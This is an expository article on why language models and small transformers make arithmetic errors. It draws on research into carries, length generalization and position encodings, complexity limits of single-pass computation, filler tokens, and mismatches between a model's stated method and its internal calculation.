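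Getting the parity of a tens digit right takes some calculation. In 37 × 18 = 666, the units digits give 7 × 8 = 56, so the carry is 5. The tens column contains 7 × 1 and 3 × 8, which add up to 31, and the carry brings the total to 36, so the tens digit is 6. A model that ignored the carry would get 31 and so an odd digit. The carry is odd for 32 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, so such a model would get the parity right only about two thirds of the time. Qwen3.5-2B probably had some information about the carry even when it wrote the wrong digit.

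Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents parity more reliably than it represents the exact digit. That would fit the finding that models represent numbers as combinations of waves. A digit's parity and its remainder when divided by 5 are enough to identify it. For instance, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2. A model that kept the parity but lost the remainder would make this kind of error. Bai's successful network did separate the digits by parity, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of another.

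So far this is only a hypothesis about the Qwen models, because Bolton and colleagues studied their answers, not their activations. There is also no simple link between parity and accuracy. Qwen3.5-0.8B kept the parity less often than the larger model but got more products right (60.8% compared with 56.4%).

The pattern changed towards the front of the longest answers. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one, which always changes the parity. Those errors look more like bad carries. Its wrong answers also differed from the right ones by only 1.1% on average. The model evidently had a good estimate of the product and some exact information about its lower digits, but could not reliably combine them into the whole answer.

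*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) also looks for partial methods, by counting answers that are wrong by exactly 10, 20 and so on up to 100. These answers have the correct units digit, and people make the same kind of mistake in long multiplication. The paper takes these near misses in the Qwen2.5 models as indirect evidence that larger models rely less on memory and more on something like an algorithm. It also found that small models did better on products that appear in a large body of text, while larger models had more trouble with carries. If the paper's interpretation is right, a carry error can be a sign that a model has begun to calculate rather than recall.

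### When the model writes out the steps

Written working can show where a multiplication goes wrong. Dziri and colleagues (2023) used it to study errors, treating a calculation as a network of small steps. They sorted errors into *local* ones, where a step has the right inputs but the wrong result, and *propagated* ones, where a step is carried out correctly on inputs spoiled by an earlier mistake. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) cites their conclusion about the models of 2023, which was that transformers match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen before and do not truly execute an algorithm.

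*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives a good example of a local error. Qwen3-8B was given the steps of long multiplication and asked to compute 62 × 79. It correctly wrote 558 for 9 × 62 and 4340 for 70 × 62, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. The addition requires no carrying. The wrong digit, 5, is also the tens digit of 558, so the model may have copied that digit instead of adding 5 and 4. If it had written 568 for the first product and then added correctly, the final answer would have contained a propagated error.

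This error does not look like ignorance of how to multiply, because the model produced both partial products, put them in the right places and failed at one easy addition. After some further training, it got the same problem right. But one example is not enough to show that the model has no trouble with the method, since some models fail repeatedly even when they are given the method.

Kasliwal's own experiments show that a model can learn some steps of a procedure and fail at another. He trained very small transformers, with about 10.6 million parameters not counting those for their vocabulary, to write out their working in arithmetic. With enough training they added and subtracted perfectly on a small test set, but in ten main runs they never got more than 8% of the multiplications right. They wrote correct products of single digits, with the correct number of zeros after each, but failed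 at the last step, where they had to add as many as nine numbers at once without writing any subtotals.

The models could therefore do most of the steps of long multiplication, and their errors came partly from the written method they had learned. Kasliwal improved a model's division by changing the written method. The original method made the model guess large parts of the answer, while the new one went through the number digit by digit, as schoolchildren do. Together with more gradual training, the change raised accuracy on single-digit division from 4.0% to 86.7%.

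Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, tried something similar with the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a general language model. They taught it four skills separately: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking a digit out of a number, and attaching a digit to the left of a number. They then trained it on complete calculations that combined the four, and report a significant improvement. One would expect this if the model had lacked the procedure, though training can also bring out a method that a model already had.

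### How well current models multiply

Claims about what language models cannot multiply have gone out of date quickly. In May 2025, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal online test, found no model that could multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all seven of the test's products right, including that one, in all five attempts. The older result is not quite comparable, because a rounding error had made the expected answer to the hardest question wrong. That product is also a well-known curiosity, so a model might have memorized it. The test does not report whether the models wrote out their working or used a tool.

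Ben Slama and Armetta found that passing simple calculations to outside software often raised the success rate to 100%. Such a score measures whether the model can recognise a multiplication and pass it on correctly, which does not require knowing how to multiply.

In July 2026, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested models on multiplication without written working. They gave each model ten solved examples and then asked for the answers to four-digit multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. They warn against reading the scores as a ranking, since they could not control how each company ran its model. Even so, the best scores show that some large models can multiply four-digit numbers without written working, which Bai's first network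 never learned to do.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 made no mistakes when both factors were 126 or less, but got 127 × 82 wrong. The method of multiplication is the same for 127 as for 126, so this single error is better evidence of an unreliable calculation than of a missing rule.

The most useful comparison tests one model under two conditions. In October 2025, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues gave leading models multiplications with numbers of up to 15 significant digits (*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*). GPT-5 scored 97.8% at its highest reasoning setting and 14.2% at its lowest. The models with long reasoning used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out that the closed models did, so the 97.8% may overstate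 what GPT-5 can compute on its own.

If GPT-5 did the work itself, it had a method for nearly all of these products, and most of its failures at the lowest setting were performance failures. It could still lack a method for multiplying without writing down the steps. Bai and colleagues could test for such a method in a two-layer network by examining how the network used each digit, but outsiders cannot examine GPT-5 this way.

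## Numbers longer than those in training, and which rule was learned

The first network that Bai and colleagues trained got almost every product wrong, so it had no method for multiplying four-digit numbers. Failure is harder to explain when a network adds two-digit numbers well but fails on three-digit ones. *Length generalization* is success on inputs longer than any seen in training. A network without it may have learned some rule other than addition, or it may have learned to add in a way that only works at familiar lengths.

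### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a similar question about people in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. They answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different operation, *quus*:

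x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum this person has done fits quus as well as it fits addition, so if they want to go on as before, perhaps they should answer 5. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks what makes it true that the person meant addition all along.

One reply is that the person is disposed to give sums, not 5s. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add, and a new version of quus could differ from addition only for those numbers. He also objects that if people's dispositions determine which rule they are following, then, as the handout *rule following* puts it, they can never make mistakes. But people do make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that this casts no doubt on whether they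 mean addition.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, apply the argument to language models, with the training set in the role of the person's past sums. They conclude that success on a finite set of test sums, even long ones, cannot establish that a model has learned addition. That seems right, but the practical question about a model is easier than Kripke's. He wanted a fact that settles the correct answer for every pair of numbers. To explain a model's errors, it is enough to know what the model computes at the lengths people use, and how. Researchers can look beyond the right answers for evidence about this:

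- **The pattern of errors.** A model that had learned quus would answer 5 to every large sum. Other wrong rules also predict particular wrong answers.
- **Internal structure.** If the same parts of a network handle every column, its method might carry over to a new column. If each column has its own parts, there may be nothing to carry over.
- **Retraining.** If a few longer sums are enough to correct the errors, most of the method was probably there already.

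Barman and colleagues argue that a model that has the rule should get gradually worse on longer numbers as its memory or precision runs out, while a sudden collapse suggests that it learned something tied to the training range. They fine-tuned several language models on 50,000 addition problems each. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94.4% of sums right within that range, but only 0.1% with numbers of 16 or 17 digits. A model with a constant error rate per column would still have got about 90% of the longer sums right.

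Slips therefore can't explain the collapse. But the collapse doesn't show that the model learned the wrong rule for adding columns, because a change of format can also cause a collapse.

### From two digits to three

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Adding a column combines two digits and an incoming carry to give a written digit and an outgoing carry. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible combinations, and all of them occur in the tens column of two-digit sums, so the training data contained every column calculation that three-digit addition needs.

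The first network had one layer and, judging by its dimensions, a few thousand parameters. It read and wrote sums one character at a time in a fixed format, such as 49+07=056, and got 92% of them right. A network that small could not have stored so many separate answers, so it must have learned some of the regularities of addition.

Shintani then put an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056. **Accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.0008**, or about four right answers in 5,000. The numbers and carries were unchanged, but the digits had shifted position. The 7, for instance, moved from the fifth character to the seventh. The network had a separate learned vector for each position in the text, and the last digits of the padded answers were at positions that its training sums never reached.

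Shintani also tried other ways of representing positions, including some that link digits with the same place value. Two of these raised the share of characters the network predicted correctly from 20% to about 35%, but it still got almost no whole answers right. The only change that helped much was training the network on the padded sums as well, which raised its accuracy on them to 44% but lowered its accuracy in the original format to 59%.

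At this stage, the network had not learned the format. It is less clear that it already had a rule it could use once it did. The extra training included padded versions of all 10,000 sums, so the network may have partly relearned addition. Training it on a handful of padded sums and testing it on the rest would be more informative.

The next problem was the hundreds place. When two-digit numbers are added, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't. A network can therefore get this digit right in every training sum by copying the carry, without learning to add hundreds digits. This rule is a real counterpart to quus, since it agrees with addition on all the training sums but differs when there are hundreds to add. For 289 + 173, it gives a hundreds digit of 1 instead of 4.

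Shintani found that a network trained on both formats treated the hundreds place as such a *carry flag*. It got none of the three-digit sums below 1,000 right, and it scored the flag digit much higher than the true digit. Extra training aimed at the hundreds place reversed that ranking, while the same amount of extra training on familiar sums did not. After the targeted training, the network got the thousands and hundreds digits right in 69% of sums with no carry into the hundreds, up from almost none. The network lacked a *rule* here, because nothing in its earlier training had required it to use the hundreds digits of the two numbers.

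Whole answers were still right less than 5% of the time. Even when the first two digits of the answer were right, the last two were both right in only 5% to 8% of cases. Shintani took a network in which further training had largely repaired the hundreds place, and compared four additional training sets of equal size:

| Additional training | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Answer of 1,000 or more |
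|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31% | 42% | 39% |
| Upper digits only | 33% | 41% | 38% |
| Lower digits only | 40% | 51% | 47% |
| Lower digits together with the correct upper digits | 54% | 70% | 59% |

The figures are the percentages of answers that were entirely correct. Practice on the lower digits helped much more when it came with the correct upper digits, so the network mainly lacked the combination of the two. A larger, two-layer network showed the same advantage and reached 72% to 75%.

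In that larger network, when the first two digits were right but the answer was wrong, the tens digit was the only error 95% to 97% of the time. This too looks like a failure of combination, but within a single column. Since the hundreds digit was right, the network had apparently used the right carry out of the tens column but written the wrong digit there. A last round of targeted training raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those of 1,000 or more, from 0.664 to 0.822, and beat the control in nine of ten runs.

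Shintani describes the last problem more specifically, as a "tens-sign error". The wrong tens digits were too low by 2.1 on average when the column produced no carry, and too high by 1.3 when it did. But random errors would show much the same pattern. If the digits in the problems are random, the correct tens digit averages about 6 when the column produces no carry and about 3 when it does. Wrong digits chosen at random would therefore be about 1.8 too low in the first case and 1.8 too high in the second. The training evidently helped, but the direction of the errors is little evidence of their cause.

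These are tiny models, and the order of the stages partly reflects the order in which Shintani repaired them. From the second stage on, the extra training presumably included real three-digit sums, so the network was no longer extending what it had learned from two-digit ones. Large language models see numbers of many lengths and layouts in training, so an extra zero probably hurts them much less. Still, the experiment shows that a network can fail to apply the 200 column rules in every column even when its training set contains all of them.

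### Helping a network line up the digits

Many attempts to improve length generalization have changed the *position encoding*, which gives a transformer information about each token's position. A separate learned vector for each position works badly on longer inputs, because the vectors for later positions get no training. ALiBi, from 2021, instead reduces the attention between tokens as the distance between them grows. This helps with long text in general, but addition also requires matching each digit with the one in the same column of the other number.

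Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, added letters as *index hints* to help the network find the digits it needed by matching letters. They also wrote the answer with its units digit first, so 54 + 37 = 91 became a5b4+a3b7>b1a9. Without these changes, networks trained from scratch did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. With both changes, most networks trained on numbers of a little over 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. When the answer was written in the usual order, the hints were enough for random sums, but networks could handle the longest carries only if their training also included more long carries.

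In 2024, McLeish and colleagues introduced *Abacus* encodings, which mark each digit's place within its own number without adding letters to the text. Barman and colleagues later tried a similar scheme on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, which they trained on numbers of up to 20 digits:

| Length of numbers | Ordinary positions | Abacus-style positions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 digits | 76.1% | 91.8% |
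| 21 or 22 digits | 0% | 72.9% |
| 23 or 24 digits | 0% | 34.2% |

The scheme indicates which digits belong together, but not how to add or carry them. The improvement therefore suggests that lining up the digits was a large part of the difficulty. It can't have been the only difficulty, since accuracy still fell by more than half when the numbers grew by two more digits.

Better information about the sum in a model's activations doesn't guarantee that it can add longer numbers either. In Llama-3.2-1B after ordinary training on addition, a probe could read the last digit of a sum from the activations only 12.7% of the time, barely above chance. Barman and colleagues then gave the model extra numerical information and trained its activations to represent features such as carries. The probe's accuracy rose to 84.8% on numbers below 1,000, but the model still got only 0.1% of sums with 18- or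 19-digit numbers right. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, also did worse on longer numbers, even when the prompt gave it a method for adding column by column. Its accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit ones, although slips in the long written working may account for some of that.

Other researchers changed the network itself. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results from running the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), Wei, whose multiplication grid also used a repeated local rule, trained a network that applies one rule at every position, using only nearby digits, and repeats it until the result stops changing. After training on 16-digit numbers, it added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. Such a network can't learn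 a special rule for the hundreds place, because it applies the same rule to every column. A general language model has to learn from its training data that the columns work the same way.

### Which tasks should extend to any length

Zhou and colleagues also conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short program in *RASP-L* solves the task at every length and the training data rule out shorter programs that work only on short inputs. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations resemble what a transformer can easily do in one forward pass. A short RASP-L program can count from one number to another at every length, and networks trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly up to a length of 150. Ordinary addition is difficult to write in RASP-L, mostly because lining up the digits requires arithmetic on their positions.

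Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of this conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They used a related language called *C-RASP*, whose programs count how many earlier tokens meet some condition and compare the counts, for example to check whether a text contains more a's than b's. Their theorem concerns an idealized learner that, for each length n, picks nearly the simplest transformer that is right on all inputs up to length n/2. If a C-RASP program with suitably limited position information solves the task, that transformer is also right on all inputs up to length n, provided n is large enough.

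Adding numbers of any length falls outside the class of tasks with this guarantee. If each number fills half of the input, the transformers covered by the theorem can process the second number using only a summary of the first. That summary holds about C log N bits, where N is the length of each half and C is fixed for a given transformer. But an N-digit number contains about 3.3N bits of information, and every digit can affect the answer. For a thousand digits, that is 3,300 bits, while the base-2 logarithm of a thousand is only about 10. However large C is, the summary becomes too small as N grows.

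The theory also predicted results on simpler tasks. Huang and colleagues trained transformers to recognize 17 kinds of letter sequence, using sequences of up to 50 letters, and tested them on sequences of 101 to 150. The transformers generalized on the 13 tasks for which they had found a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for this kind of question, and *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses a version of it to explain why addition is hard to extend to longer numbers. But transformers may still generalize over a useful range on tasks without the guarantee, and the theorem covers only transformers with learned absolute position encodings or no position encodings.

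Even for tasks with the guarantee, the theorem does not specify how long the training examples must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first numerical bounds on this length in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, for certain networks with one or two layers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) then proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no general method can compute the required length, even for C-RASP programs of depth two, which correspond to two-layer transformers.

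Their proof works by contradiction. Suppose a method could take a limit on program size and return a length N such that any two programs within that limit that ever differ do so on some input no longer than N. One could then find out whether two programs always agree by testing them on every input up to length N. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any system of whole-number equations into a C-RASP program that accepts a text only if its letter counts solve the equations. Comparing this program with one that accepts nothing would reveal whether the equations have a solution. But mathematicians have proved that no general method can decide that for all such equations, so no general method can compute N.

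This is a little like Kripke's problem, in that no formula gives the length of examples needed to rule out every possible quus. Limiting the possible rules further makes the problem easier. Yang and colleagues show that the required length can be computed for transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision throughout, as real computers do, although it may grow exponentially with the size of the program. A transformer of a given size can also compute only some of the functions Kripke's sceptic could propose. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove that if two fixed-precision transformers of known size agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they agree on all longer ones too.

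Rival rules can agree on every example below that length, so adding more of them may not help, and longer examples can be far more useful. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers, however, could add 60-digit ones, while more data made little difference beyond a certain amount.

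A task can also become harder to learn as inputs get longer, even if a network can solve it at every length. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated the share of a small network's possible parameter settings that solve a task perfectly at length n. For the task of returning the symbol at a given position, the share falls in proportion to 1/n³, so doubling the length makes perfect settings eight times rarer. At ten times the training length, their network was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they changed how the network handled positions so that the share fell only in proportion to 1/n, accuracy rose to 85%. Addition requires many such lookups, because the network has to find the matching digits for every column. A network may therefore learn to find digits accurately enough for its training sums but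 not for longer ones.

### Never learned, or tied to positions

Wei takes the strictest view of these failures: because addition has no exceptions, a model that scores below 100% "has not learned the rule at all" and has only found a pattern that happens to match it in training. Wei argues that a child who understands addition does not occasionally calculate that 2 + 2 = 5.

This is too strict as a general standard. People who understand addition do make mistakes in long sums, and if every mistake showed that someone was following a different rule, nobody could misapply a rule. Kripke raised this objection to the view that a person's dispositions determine which rule they are following.

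Wei has a better case if the standard applies only to systematic failures, such as getting nearly every sum wrong beyond a certain length. Someone who could add 49 and 07 but not 049 and 007 would seem not to understand what the digits stand for. But it would be unhelpful to say only that Shintani's network never understood addition, because its failures with padded sums and the carry flag, though both systematic, had different causes and needed different training.

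The other view is that the network has learned the rule but can apply it only at particular positions. The results with index hints and Abacus-style positions give this some support, because the networks added numbers longer than any in training. But those networks had the extra position information during training, so the results show that better positions help a network learn a rule that extends to longer numbers. They don't show that the networks that failed already had such a rule. Researchers could test that by taking a network that fails on padded sums and, without retraining it, giving each digit the position it had in the original format. If the network then succeeded, its earlier error would be an access failure.

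The carry flag doesn't fit this view. The network could add two-digit numbers but had never learned a rule for adding hundreds digits, so better positions could not have helped it apply one. These mixed results suggest that "can it add?" is too broad a question for a network like this. It had a method for some columns in one layout and needed further training to learn the rest.

The closest parallel in large models is probably the misaligned sums that Bie and colleagues found in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In these sums, a model may add every pair of digits correctly and still get the wrong total because it paired the wrong digits.

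## Answers given without written working

In most of the experiments described so far, models were asked for only the answer. Written working can make a large difference, as GPT-5's scores on long multiplications showed. This is partly because a model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in a single forward pass.

### How many steps fit in one pass

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models arithmetic problems such as

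(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means dividing and rounding down. The division has to wait for −35 × 23, and the multiplication by −68 has to wait for the division. The longest chain of this kind has five steps. The sixth operation, 77 − −56, can happen at any point before the last subtraction.

A transformer's layers run in order. One layer can do many calculations side by side, but none of them can use another's result until the next layer. The number of layers is also fixed, so Qwen3-235B uses the same 94 layers for 2 + 2 as for a page of algebra. If a problem takes more successive steps than the layers can perform, and there is no shortcut, the model cannot solve it in one pass.

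Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites a proof that a transformer producing a single token can solve only problems in TC⁰.

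Some problems that sound simple probably lie outside this class. One example is tracking where five cups end up after a series of swaps. People follow the swaps one at a time, and nobody has found a circuit of fixed depth that works for lists of every length, or proved that none exists. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, name similar problems, such as evaluating nested logical formulas, and note that placing them outside TC⁰ depends on "standard complexity conjectures". The limit concerns lists of unbounded length, so a deep enough model could still follow twenty swaps in one pass.

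Written working removes this limit because the model can reuse its intermediate results. Once it has worked out that −35 × 23 is −805, it can write the number down, and the next pass can use it from the first layer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) cites proofs that transformers with enough written steps can, in principle, solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

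Running the same layers repeatedly also adds sequential steps, as *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains, and it goes beyond TC⁰ if the number of repeats grows with the size of the problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses such a technique, called recurrent depth. The argument based on a fixed number of layers may therefore not apply to every current model.

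### Multiplication is not too deep

It is tempting to blame this limit for failures at long multiplication, but multiplication is itself in TC⁰.

Addition is too, even though a carry seems to have to travel one column at a time. A circuit can find all the carries at once by checking the same condition for every column simultaneously. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9. In 1234 + 8766, the units add up to 10 and the other columns to 9, so the carry runs all the way to the front.

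Multiplication takes more work because each column contains many partial products. However, circuits with majority gates can add a long list of numbers in a fixed number of layers. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) proves that the whole long-multiplication worksheet, including the carries, is in TC⁰.

A shortage of sequential steps therefore can't explain every wrong product. Bai and colleagues' first network failed, but another network with the same two layers learned to multiply perfectly. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that transformers are much better at addition than at multiplication, although both are in TC⁰. Multiplication is more sensitive to changes in its input. A digit of a sum usually depends on a few nearby digits, while a middle digit of a product can change with almost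 any change to the lower digits of the factors. Multiplication also needs more numerical precision. The paper cites a result that transformers with fixed precision can add numbers of any length but cannot multiply them.

TC⁰ describes what some transformer could compute, and says nothing about what a particular one has learned.

### Katzir's objection

If a model can fail because it has too few steps, the distinction between competence and performance should apply to it. Katzir denies that it does, because he thinks extra time cannot help a language model. People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but with more time they can often work out who did what. Linguists infer that people know the grammar and fail because their working memory is limited. When Katzir gave ChatGPT a similar sentence in 2023 and then told it to think a bit longer, it did no better.

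Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), including Katzir, apply the argument to current models in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. They see "no reason to think that more (or less) time and working memory" would change how models handle such sentences or verb agreement.

The test with ChatGPT was weak because telling a model to think longer gives it no more forward passes unless it writes more before answering.

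Written working is the obvious way to give a model more time, and it often helps enormously. But it doesn't cleanly answer Katzir, because the model also gets a plan and intermediate results to read, which make each step easier than the original question. A better test would give the model more room to compute without giving it anything useful to read.

### Counting to 300 before answering

In December 2025, Greenblatt ran such a test on 907 mostly easy competition problems, mainly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. Greenblatt gave the model ten solved examples and told it to reply immediately with just a number. In one version, the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer, and in another, the problem appeared five times.

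Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of the problems right without filler or repetition of the problem, and 51% with either one. The difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the filler). With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the model got 90.6% right. Filler and repetition helped more on generated arithmetic like the expression above, where counting to 100 raised accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7% and repeating the problem raised it to 59.8%.

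*Filler tokens* like these are the same for every problem, so they can't contain a hint about the answer. But the model runs its layers at each of their positions, so it can do more calculations in parallel. Unlike written working, they don't let it do a longer chain of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that an idealized transformer with a fixed number of layers, plus a number of blank tokens that grows as a power of the input's length, can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰.

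Another reason repeating the problem may help is that each token can draw only on earlier ones. The model processes the start of the first copy without any information from the end, but throughout the second copy it can draw on the whole problem.

Pfau and colleagues had already shown that a small network could learn to use filler. They trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero. Each item was a short row of digits, and the digits in each position were added separately, without carrying. In principle, the network can use each filler dot to add one pair of items, then look for a third item that completes the sum in the next layer. The network got every answer right with dots but failed without them. It learned to use the dots only after training that included worked examples with the same parallel structure. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which had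 no such training, gained nothing from filler in earlier tests.

Greenblatt's result is a good answer to the general form of Katzir's objection. Opus 4.5 had the same parameters and the same problems with and without filler, and it solved more of them when the filler gave it more room to compute. The filler does change the input, so Katzir could reply that the model is only applying its one fixed function to a different text. But giving a person blank paper also changes their surroundings, and nobody thinks the paper teaches them grammar. The narrower form of the objection may still hold, since Greenblatt did not test nested sentences or verb agreement.

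The gain from filler is small compared with the gain from reasoning. On at least 39% of the problems, Opus 4.5 found the answer with reasoning but not with filler. Those failures are poor evidence that the model had no method for solving the problems, though it may have had no method it could use when answering immediately.

### Whether the wording did it

Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler was there "to give you extra space to process the problem". A reader suggested that the model might take this as a sign that people expected a correct answer, in which case the wording would be doing the work. Greenblatt then tried other versions of the prompt on Opus 4.5:

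| Prompt | Problems right |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Filler promised but left out | 45.8% |

The promise alone had almost no effect, and the filler worked just as well when the prompt described it as a distraction. This is strong evidence against the suggestion, at least for Opus 4.5.

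How the filler affects the answer is less clear. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8%. Counting did not help Qwen3-235B, but other filler did, and the best kind depended on how many solved examples came first. In one setting, some filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication even though the researchers prevented the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, including the question. That improvement can't have come from extra computation on the question. The added tokens may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention.

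Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons that have little to do with calculation. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication to nearly zero because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. In Greenblatt's tests, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on generated arithmetic from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problems raised it to 68.3%.

The evidence of extra calculation is better for two other models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. In another task, models had to add a given number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. The researchers took pairs of problems with the same number but different facts, and copied the stored activations at the filler positions from the first problem into the second. With 100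 dots, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots were identical in both problems, so the difference must have come from what the model had computed at those positions.

The same researchers examined where intermediate values appeared while DeepSeek V3 solved equations. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position, with those from earlier steps in earlier layers. With 25 filler dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. With written working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This was a visual comparison on one task, but it fits the idea that filler adds width and written working adds depth.

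There is no such internal evidence for Opus 4.5. Extra work on the problem seems the most likely explanation for most of its improvement, though other effects of the added tokens may account for some of it.

### About three minutes of human work

In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and several partner groups measured how much models can do without written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, reports tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time a person would need for each question. The model's *time horizon* is the time at which this curve crosses 50%.

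GPT-5.5's time horizon was about three minutes. Since 2019, the best models' horizon has doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Another measure of difficulty was the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve a question. By that measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

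These figures are only a rough guide to how much models can compute before answering. Some of the questions tested recall, which may need little computation. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for many benchmarks. Answering immediately may also be unfamiliar to models trained to reason, so Ward and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

The human times for arithmetic also assume that people have a calculator. Someone with a calculator can multiply two four-digit numbers in seconds, so this is rated as a very easy task, although it involves 16 partial products and many carries. A time horizon of three minutes is therefore a poor guide to how long a multiplication GPT-5.5 can do without written working.

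If a problem would take a person half an hour, even with a calculator, GPT-5.5's failure to answer it immediately is weak evidence that it doesn't know how to solve it. Letting the model write out its working would be a fairer test, though it can also make mistakes in long written calculations.

### Calculations that failed and calculations that never took place

When a model answers without written working, a wrong answer may come from a failed calculation or from no calculation. The model's own explanation may not show which. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fairly small model, compared the model's written descriptions of its calculations with what researchers could trace inside it.

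For one problem, 36 + 59, the researchers found parallel routes to the answer. One estimated the sum at around 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

The model did calculate the sum, but not by the method given in its explanation, so its explanation of an error could also be wrong. If the rough estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also the result of forgetting to carry. The model's explanation might then have been that it forgot the carry, which would have fitted the digits even though its method involved no carrying.

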